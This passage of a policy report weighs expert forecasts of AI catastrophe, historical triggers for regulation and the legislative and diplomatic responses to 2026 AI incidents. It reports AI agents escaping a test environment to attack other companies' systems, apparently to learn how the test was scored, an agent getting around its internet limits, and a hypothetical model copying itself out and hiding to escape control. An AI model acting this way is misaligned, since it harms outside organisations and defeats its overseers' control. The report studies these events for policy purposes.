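Someone who puts these two chances at 90% and 11% gets a combined risk of about 10%, and so does someone who puts them at 12% and 83%. The first person should mostly want better methods of control, while the second should watch for signs that such systems are coming and be ready to stop them. Neither estimate shows whether restraint would lower the risk.

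In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun calls large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system also needs a working model of the physical world and the ability to plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that these models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those they learned from, and he disputes that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Marcus also signed the 2023 open letter in favor of a six-month pause in training the largest models, so someone can doubt that AI will advance quickly and still want restraint.

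Forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates, and so away from the sceptics' view. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey, that date was 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* likewise found that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact within nine months. But these dates are uncertain. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098.

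Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI would resist human control. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that social animals like us have that wish because of evolution. People worried about AI usually reply that a system without that wish could still resist being switched off in order to finish its task.

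Others object to the quality of the argument. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that predictions of extinction give too little detail to test. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, adds that making a virus depends on getting every temperature right and every step in order, so an AI's design would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's point is strong against current systems but weaker against the ones Larsen has in mind, though Khlaaf's complaint applies to those because nobody can test them yet.

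Researchers are most evenly split over whether to slow AI development. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews got a similar answer in October 2026 from 103 researchers, almost 40% of whom wanted to slow the most advanced systems. By contrast, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. Researchers therefore come closest to agreeing on an expert research programme, and a treaty to slow AI would have to go ahead without a consensus among them.

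### What would change forecasters' minds

If the two sides disagree only because they have different information, sharing it should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and debated for weeks, but neither group changed its estimate much.

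They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The arithmetic of forecasting helps explain why. A consistent forecast r has to satisfy

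r = q × r<sub>yes</sub> + (1 − q) × r<sub>no</sub>

where q is the chance that the evaluator finds the ability, and r<sub>yes</sub> and r<sub>no</sub> are the forecasts a person would make after each answer. Take an invented sceptic at 0.12% who gives the finding a 5% chance and would then go up to 1%. If the evaluator found nothing, the sceptic would have to go down to about 0.07%. An equally invented worrier at 20%, who gives the finding an even chance and would go up to 25%, would have to go down to 15%. A positive finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by eight, yet the gap between them would widen from about 20 points to 24. Legislators should therefore pay more attention to how far each side moves than to whether the two sides meet.

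The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably become very powerful by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly harm could come and whether people would have time to respond. The Institute's 2026 panel had a similar disagreement. Some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

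The study was small, and both groups answered before the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a badly built test environment. That is some way short of the ability described in the crux, but closer than anything the forecasters had seen. If the sceptics answered sincerely, they should have raised their estimates a little since then.

### Experts who work for the producers

Many of the most prominent warnings come from people paid by AI companies. CFC makers employed scientists too, but mostly to argue that their product was safe. Critics of AI companies suspect them of doing the opposite, talking up godlike systems to impress investors. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a 2023 statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference". Others noted at the time that some executives who signed the public letters could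 have paused development themselves.

Where researchers work appears to affect what they believe. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some interviewees said this was because believers leave universities to join the companies, and some attributed it to the need to please investors. But academics face pressures too. One said that colleagues who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another interviewee mentioned fear of losing funding.

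Concern is common among people whom the companies don't pay, which is the best reply to the critics. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents frontier companies, because they publish less than they used to, and its median estimate was still 10%. *Measuring the Machine* also cites a 2022 survey of 327 members of an academic society for language technology, in which 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* accepts that insiders have a reason to exaggerate, but points out that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence soon. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, recently called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while admitting that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence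 Could Kill Humans*.

Commercial incentives give more reason to doubt AI company employees' claims about short timelines than their warnings about danger. A company benefits if people believe its next model will be extraordinarily capable, so its employees' claims about speed deserve some skepticism. It benefits less obviously if people believe the model might kill its customers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Signing required little of the employees, so the statement is modest evidence of how worried they are. Outsiders would learn more from the employees' unpublished test results.

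### What a shared assessment would need

Before the ozone talks, governments had relied on separate national reports that reached different conclusions. The 1986 review replaced these with a single report. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it, with sponsorship from NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others. Delegates could then stop arguing about which report to believe, although the review did not settle every dispute.

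AI already has a joint report, but Bengio and the other experts who write it can't make companies hand over data, and they don't recommend policies. TIME reported that the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition. For Washington and Beijing to both accept an assessment, each would have to trust its authors. People familiar with Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that scepticism about an intelligence explosion is widespread in China, though the evidence for this is thin. Finke suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to address each one. He expects their answers to conflict at first, but hopes they will converge as the risks become more apparent.

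The 2023 experiment suggests that bringing the two sides together will not be enough. An assessment body could do more by having them agree on tests in advance, and by publishing separate estimates of when dangerous abilities will arrive, how likely loss of control would then be, and how much a given form of restraint would reduce the risk. It would need sceptics such as LeCun among its authors, legal access to unreleased models, and funding from neither AI companies nor groups campaigning against them. The funding condition is hard to meet. For example, a September 2026 survey found that most of the national security professionals who responded saw the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) discloses that the Future of Life Institute supported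 the survey.

The body should also study remedies as carefully as dangers. The ozone agreement had a technology panel for this, but AI experts have hardly begun to assess what a six-month delay would achieve. The body would have to work quickly, too. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey, and by then companies had replaced the models its respondents had in mind several times.

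## What kinds of event have moved governments

Some forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to force governments to act in time. They are counting on a trigger, an event that makes previously blocked action politically possible. Governments have responded to some disasters within months and to others hardly at all, and the number of deaths explains little of the difference.

### Why some disasters change policy

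In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published an account of how issues reach a government's agenda, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens and large change becomes possible. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory of organisations, in which solutions often exist before anyone has matched them to a problem.

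Opportunities for government action pass quickly, so someone has to have a proposal ready. When scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, for example, governments had already signed a framework convention.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later gave the term a stricter meaning, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) set out in *During Disaster*. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm, or reveal possible harm, to a particular place or community, and officials and the public must learn of it at about the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

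Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed a law in 1990. Proposals already existed, and pictures of oil-covered wildlife increased political support for action.

Attention alone often achieves much less. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which rarely change policy because each side promotes its own explanation and remedy. They also cite research finding that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, whereas repeated experience of the same problem often does.

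### Three nuclear accidents and a pandemic

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released too little radiation to cause measurable harm, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

After the accident, American regulators changed operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own institute, which inspected plants and compared their performance so that companies would press the worst performers to improve. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that safety rules were already getting stricter, so the accident reinforced a trend more than it started one. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident did not lead to a treaty.

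The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had disclosed the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both Cold War blocs belonged, convened experts from 62 countries, who drafted two conventions within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. One required countries to warn others of an accident, and the other dealt with emergency help. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

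The drafters worked so fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and the Soviet Union had helped write the ones on reporting accidents. The drafters also asked fairly little of governments. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that a country had to give warning only if contamination was likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The convention left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to disclose serious ones. Hans Blix, the IAEA's head, called the text "the common denominator that was achievable today".

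Neither convention required anyone to run a reactor more safely. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it has no penalties. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a shock can quickly produce an agreement to share information, but much weaker evidence that it can produce one on restraint. Restraint came instead from individual countries. Italy closed all its plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

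In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Japan's Fukushima plant. The accident received the highest international severity rating, which only Chernobyl had received before, although Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* describes Fukushima as less severe overall. IAEA members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed adding stricter design rules to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. Japan shut all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, while Britain went on planning new reactors.

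COVID-19 was far deadlier than any of these accidents. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no enforcement powers and left the terms for sharing samples of dangerous viruses to later talks, and the United States stayed out of it.

DeLeo and colleagues find that the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it spread worldwide over months and officials knew of it before the public did. The US Congress had still passed eleven laws on it by September 2020, including one that authorised $2 trillion in economic relief. But these laws dealt with the current pandemic and did little to prevent another.

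Governments also argued about where the virus came from. In 2023 AI Impacts found that the possibility of a laboratory leak had not significantly changed policy. President Trump paused federal funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, but not until May 2025. The dispute over the virus's origin seems to have delayed that response but not prevented it.

### What so few cases can show

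A study of warning shots, written with AI in mind, compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. These cases were chosen because they are well documented, are often cited in debates about AI, and differ in how much cooperation followed. The study concludes that an event is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions.

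The table applies these conditions to the nuclear accidents and the pandemic. The judgements are rough.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA | World Health Organization, with weak powers |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | None | Large | Small | Worldwide |
| Political alignment | Little demand for a treaty | Yes, on warning and help | No, on stricter rules | Partial |
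| Available solution | National reforms | Existing guidelines | Proposed treaty amendment | Existing health regulations, which many thought too weak |
| Time to a binding agreement | None reached | 5 months | None reached | More than 5 years |

The IAEA existed during all three nuclear accidents, so its existence can't explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties, though it helps explain why they came so quickly. Chernobyl was the only one of the three that harmed other countries, but COVID-19 spread worldwide and the response was slow. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four or five cases cover too few of these combinations to show which conditions are necessary.

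This reasoning may also be circular. Anyone who judges whether politics was favourable already knows what happened, and the best evidence that governments were willing to sign a treaty is often that they signed it. The study acknowledges that its conditions overlap and calls the result a rough map.

COVID-19 shows that millions of deaths do not guarantee a fast or strong agreement. The study also mentions that governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster, so a disaster isn't always necessary. Because the study counts only international agreements as success, it gives less weight to quieter changes, such as when nuclear operators around the world responded to Chernobyl by copying the inspection methods that American companies had developed in response to Three Mile Island.

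### Tests for an AI warning shot

An analysis posted on an online forum by supporters of a halt to superintelligence sets a more demanding test. The event must be likely, come early enough, and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must then blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. The analysis applies most of these criteria to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that there may well be no event that would produce an adequate response.

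Their result depends partly on what they count as an adequate response. They would consider a cyberattack a wasted warning if it led governments to spend heavily on defence, because AI development would continue. Someone who thinks an expert programme is enough would call the same outcome a success.

A campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that people need some idea of what an event would mean before they can treat it as a warning. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. Investigators might well connect the deaths sooner, but her broader point fits Kingdon's account.

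Chatham House is more hopeful that a crisis could move governments to act. It studied the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and expects action to be most likely after a crisis that damages infrastructure or the economy in all the major powers about equally, and least likely after one whose origin is disputed.

### Four possible triggers

**Infrastructure failure in several countries.** If an AI agent shut down power grids across several countries for a week, everyone would notice. Some serious cyberattacks have drawn much less attention. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to panic buying and the White House got involved.

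Investigators could probably establish that AI was involved. It would be harder to decide whether to blame the model, the company running it or an attacker. If a hostile state had used the agent, people would direct most of their anger at that state, but the case for restraint would be much stronger if the agent had acted against its operators' intentions. An event like this could happen fairly early because it would not require superintelligence.

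Governments would probably respond to a serious AI incident by improving their defences first. The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, governments could use existing central banks and regulators to write much stricter banking rules. AI has no international body with comparable authority, so requiring governments to warn each other about dangerous incidents seems more achievable than limiting AI training.

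**An outbreak that AI helped someone cause.** This would be the most frightening of the four and perhaps the hardest to attribute. Scientists might be unable to tell whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory, let alone whether a chatbot had helped. A company's records could show how its model was involved, but the company might have deleted them, and a careful attacker could avoid creating any by running an open-weight model on a private computer.

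Timing is also a problem, because governments coping with an epidemic would have little attention left for AI while developers continued their work. Governments would probably pay for vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and might use more AI in all of these. A foiled plot could be a more useful warning than an outbreak if police found the suspects' conversations with a model, because the evidence would be clear and there would be no epidemic to manage.

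**An escape from control that hurts nobody.** A developer might discover that its model had copied itself onto outside computers and hidden there, then delete every copy. The developer's records could make the cause clear if it published them and let outsiders check them. An escape like this would also leave the most time to act. But there would be no victims to show on television, and sceptics could blame a badly built test environment, as Jerry Kaplan did after the real escape of July 2026.

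Three Mile Island is the closest precedent, and it suggests that national licensing rules and an industry inspection body are more likely than a treaty. International action could be easier in this case, though, because copies of a model might readily reach data centres in other countries, which would give those governments a direct interest. If the developer could not delete the copies, the evidence of danger would be even stronger, but it might come too late for prevention.

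**Mass job loss.** Kingdon would have called mass unemployment an indicator, a statistic that officials gradually come to see as evidence of a problem. It would build up over months, too slowly to be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Economists would argue over how much of it to blame on AI rather than interest rates or trade, but voters might make up their minds before economists agreed.

Public anger can also affect a technology that did not cause the harm. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events behind European restrictions on genetically modified crops, although it rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. Anger about losing jobs to AI could similarly help people who want to restrain AI for other reasons. More direct responses to job losses would be support for workers, taxes on automation or limits on using AI in certain jobs. These might reduce investment in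 new models, but they would not make any model easier to control. The anger might also come too late, because systems able to replace most office workers could probably do much of the work of AI research too.

### Whether to wait for a trigger

Many people who work on AI risk object to hoping for a warning shot, because that means hoping that people get hurt and because the first serious loss of control might be impossible to recover from. Governments that wait for a warning shot are also less prepared to act on it. The Chernobyl conventions took five months because experts had already agreed on much of their content, and no comparable draft on AI has the backing of both the US and Chinese governments.

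Others argue that no trigger is necessary. Concern about AI has grown quickly without a catastrophe, and politicians would be among the victims of a loss of control, which gives them a personal reason to act. The early talks on nuclear disarmament, which supporters of this argument cite, followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they failed. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties are better examples, though they mostly ruled out weapons in places where nobody had yet put them. Giving up frontier AI would be a much bigger sacrifice. Y2K repairs were expensive and came before any disaster, but they had a fixed deadline. Growing concern about AI could be enough if it leads to funding or binding rules before the danger arrives.

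A shock could also make governments speed up. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public saw that a rocket able to carry a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead. The United States created NASA the next year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. This fits Kingdon's account well, because the engineer Vannevar Bush had called for generous federal support for science in 1945, and Sputnik created the political support for it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit came ten years after the launch.

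An AI event could resemble Sputnik, which harmed nobody and showed what a rival could do, or Chernobyl, which did most of its damage in the country that had built the reactor. If one army's AI-designed drones easily defeated another's, other governments would want the same technology. An AI agent that acted against its own developer would give them more reason to hold back. Many events would be ambiguous. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory, American officials might see a shared danger or proof that China was ahead. They would be more likely to judge correctly if the two governments had already agreed to share the evidence.

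## How governments, companies and the public have responded to AI incidents

During 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations, and a researcher's resignation set off a worldwide argument about whether AI could kill everyone. None of the incidents is reported to have injured anyone, so the year offers some evidence on whether AI incidents can trigger action before a disaster happens. By early December, companies had paused some of their work and legislators had written many bills, but almost no new binding rules limited what American developers could build.

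### What happened

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test in July spent several days attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Common Dreams mentions further hacking incidents at OpenAI and Google. Another case that year involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

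Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, and his post received 153 million views in its first 36 hours. He revealed no new breach, but alarm peaked after the post, about seven weeks after OpenAI had admitted its agents' part in the July attack. This fits the argument that people need some idea of what an event means before they treat it as a warning. The attack had shown what agents could do, and Coxon then told a far larger audience where he thought such systems were heading.

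### Pauses by the developers

In August OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Within days the company announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to agents having probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

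These steps delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so they went beyond statements of concern. But OpenAI alone decided how long each pause lasted, and outsiders had little way to check what it had stopped. Six days after restarting its largest run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cyberattacks two days earlier.

### Laws and bills

Most of the binding rules on AI developers in the United States came from states and predated the incidents. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. New York finalized a similar law in the spring, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In February, the White House helped stop a similar Republican bill in Utah, telling a state senator it considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House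 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress had also started work on AI legislation before the July attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan on 4 June, five weeks before the attack. More than 200 state legislators objected to its three-year freeze on state AI laws. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. The provision on internal use is important because OpenAI had not released the model involved in the July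 attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, responds to the attack more directly. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill might well not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured tests.

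In September, senators from both parties worked on a stronger bill that would give developers a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 16 September, however, the chance to pass anything before the November elections had essentially gone (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). House Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home to campaign, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess.

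Two other bills would go much further. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safeguards. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems in July, so the ban could reach systems much closer to today's than its title suggests, depending on how many criteria a system must meet.

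The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that, within three days of Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted it, so he has a reason to see momentum. The speed is still notable, though it owed much to preparation, since the public call for a ban dates from October 2025. There is no sign that either bill is close to passing.

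The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable.

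### Talks between Washington and Beijing

World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in the week of 21 September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On the morning of his summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

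At their summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the incident channel was newer than the dialogue.

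Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he instead announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

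That goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 statement in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Global Times (2026) quotes Xi as saying the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account names no specific safety mechanism.

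The Shenzhen understanding also has little to do with what went wrong in 2026. Even if a country's military keeps a person in charge of every strike, a developer in that country can still lose control of its agents during a test.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda, so any result on AI would more likely come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole. They also have tariffs to settle there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

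| Response | Date | Force | Reach | Under way before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | January 2026 and January 2027 | Binding | State | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Binding if passed | National | Yes, as a draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Binding if passed | National | Unclear |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | August and September 2026 | Voluntary | Company | No |
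| Bills to ban superintelligence | 3 September (US) and 8 September 2026 (UK) | Binding if passed | National, with an international aim | The public call for a ban was |
| Declaration by 22 countries | 21 September 2026 | Voluntary | International | Unclear |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Voluntary | International | Partly, through talks in 2024 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | National | Unclear |
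| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | 19 November 2026 | Voluntary and unwritten | International | Partly, through the 2024 nuclear statement |

No response in the table is both binding and international. The clearest binding step the US government took in the autumn was the November chip rule, which places no new limits on American developers.

### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing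 too fast, poll finds*. Slightly under half gave the same importance to competing with China, which suggests that the public is less concerned with that race than its leaders are.

A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position closer to the developers' pauses than to a ban.

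Respondents could support human control without weighing its possible drawbacks, because the AP-NORC question did not mention higher prices, slower growth or delays to new medicines. Government protection for workers had about as much support. The poll also gave politicians only a modest reason to compete on the issue. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party with it.

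### What they voted on

AI mattered more to voters in November's midterms than sceptics might have expected. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. But accounts differ on what the question covered. Crowell & Moring say it covered AI and data centres together, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

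Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres. They sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

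People mostly object to data centres because of electricity bills, the local environment and the few jobs they create. Blocking a data centre in one town does not make any AI model safer, and the owner may build it in another state. Still, this opposition is connected to concern about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) finds that a majority of voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters also oppose having a data centre nearby. Some of the winning candidates also want to restrain AI development. William Lawrence of Michigan, who built his House campaign on opposition to local data centres, called for a pause in AI development. The state's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design their own successors.

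Street protests have been much smaller. A photograph published with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what its caption calls "a small group" outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety in October. One photograph is weak evidence, but no AI demonstration seems to have come near the turnout that Women Strike for Peace claimed in 1961. Legislators have more reason to fear people who give up a working day to protest than people who spend a few seconds viewing a post like Coxon's.

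### What held stronger action back

Fear of losing to China did much to block limits on American developers. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". In an interview quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He said this four months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An official who blames every attack on a rival will treat the next incident as a reason to speed up, much as Americans treated Sputnik.

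The incidents also had no victims whom voters could picture. Three Mile Island had none either, but American regulators could respond quickly because Congress had already given a nuclear commission power over every reactor in the country. No federal agency had similar power over AI models in July, so even officials who wanted to act needed a new law first.

The worst breaches began inside tests, so people could treat them as laboratory accidents, as Jerry Kaplan did. Lieu's bill excludes structured tests for a sensible reason, since developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. But a test is no longer contained once the agents reach another company's computers, and a law could treat it as a reportable incident from that point.

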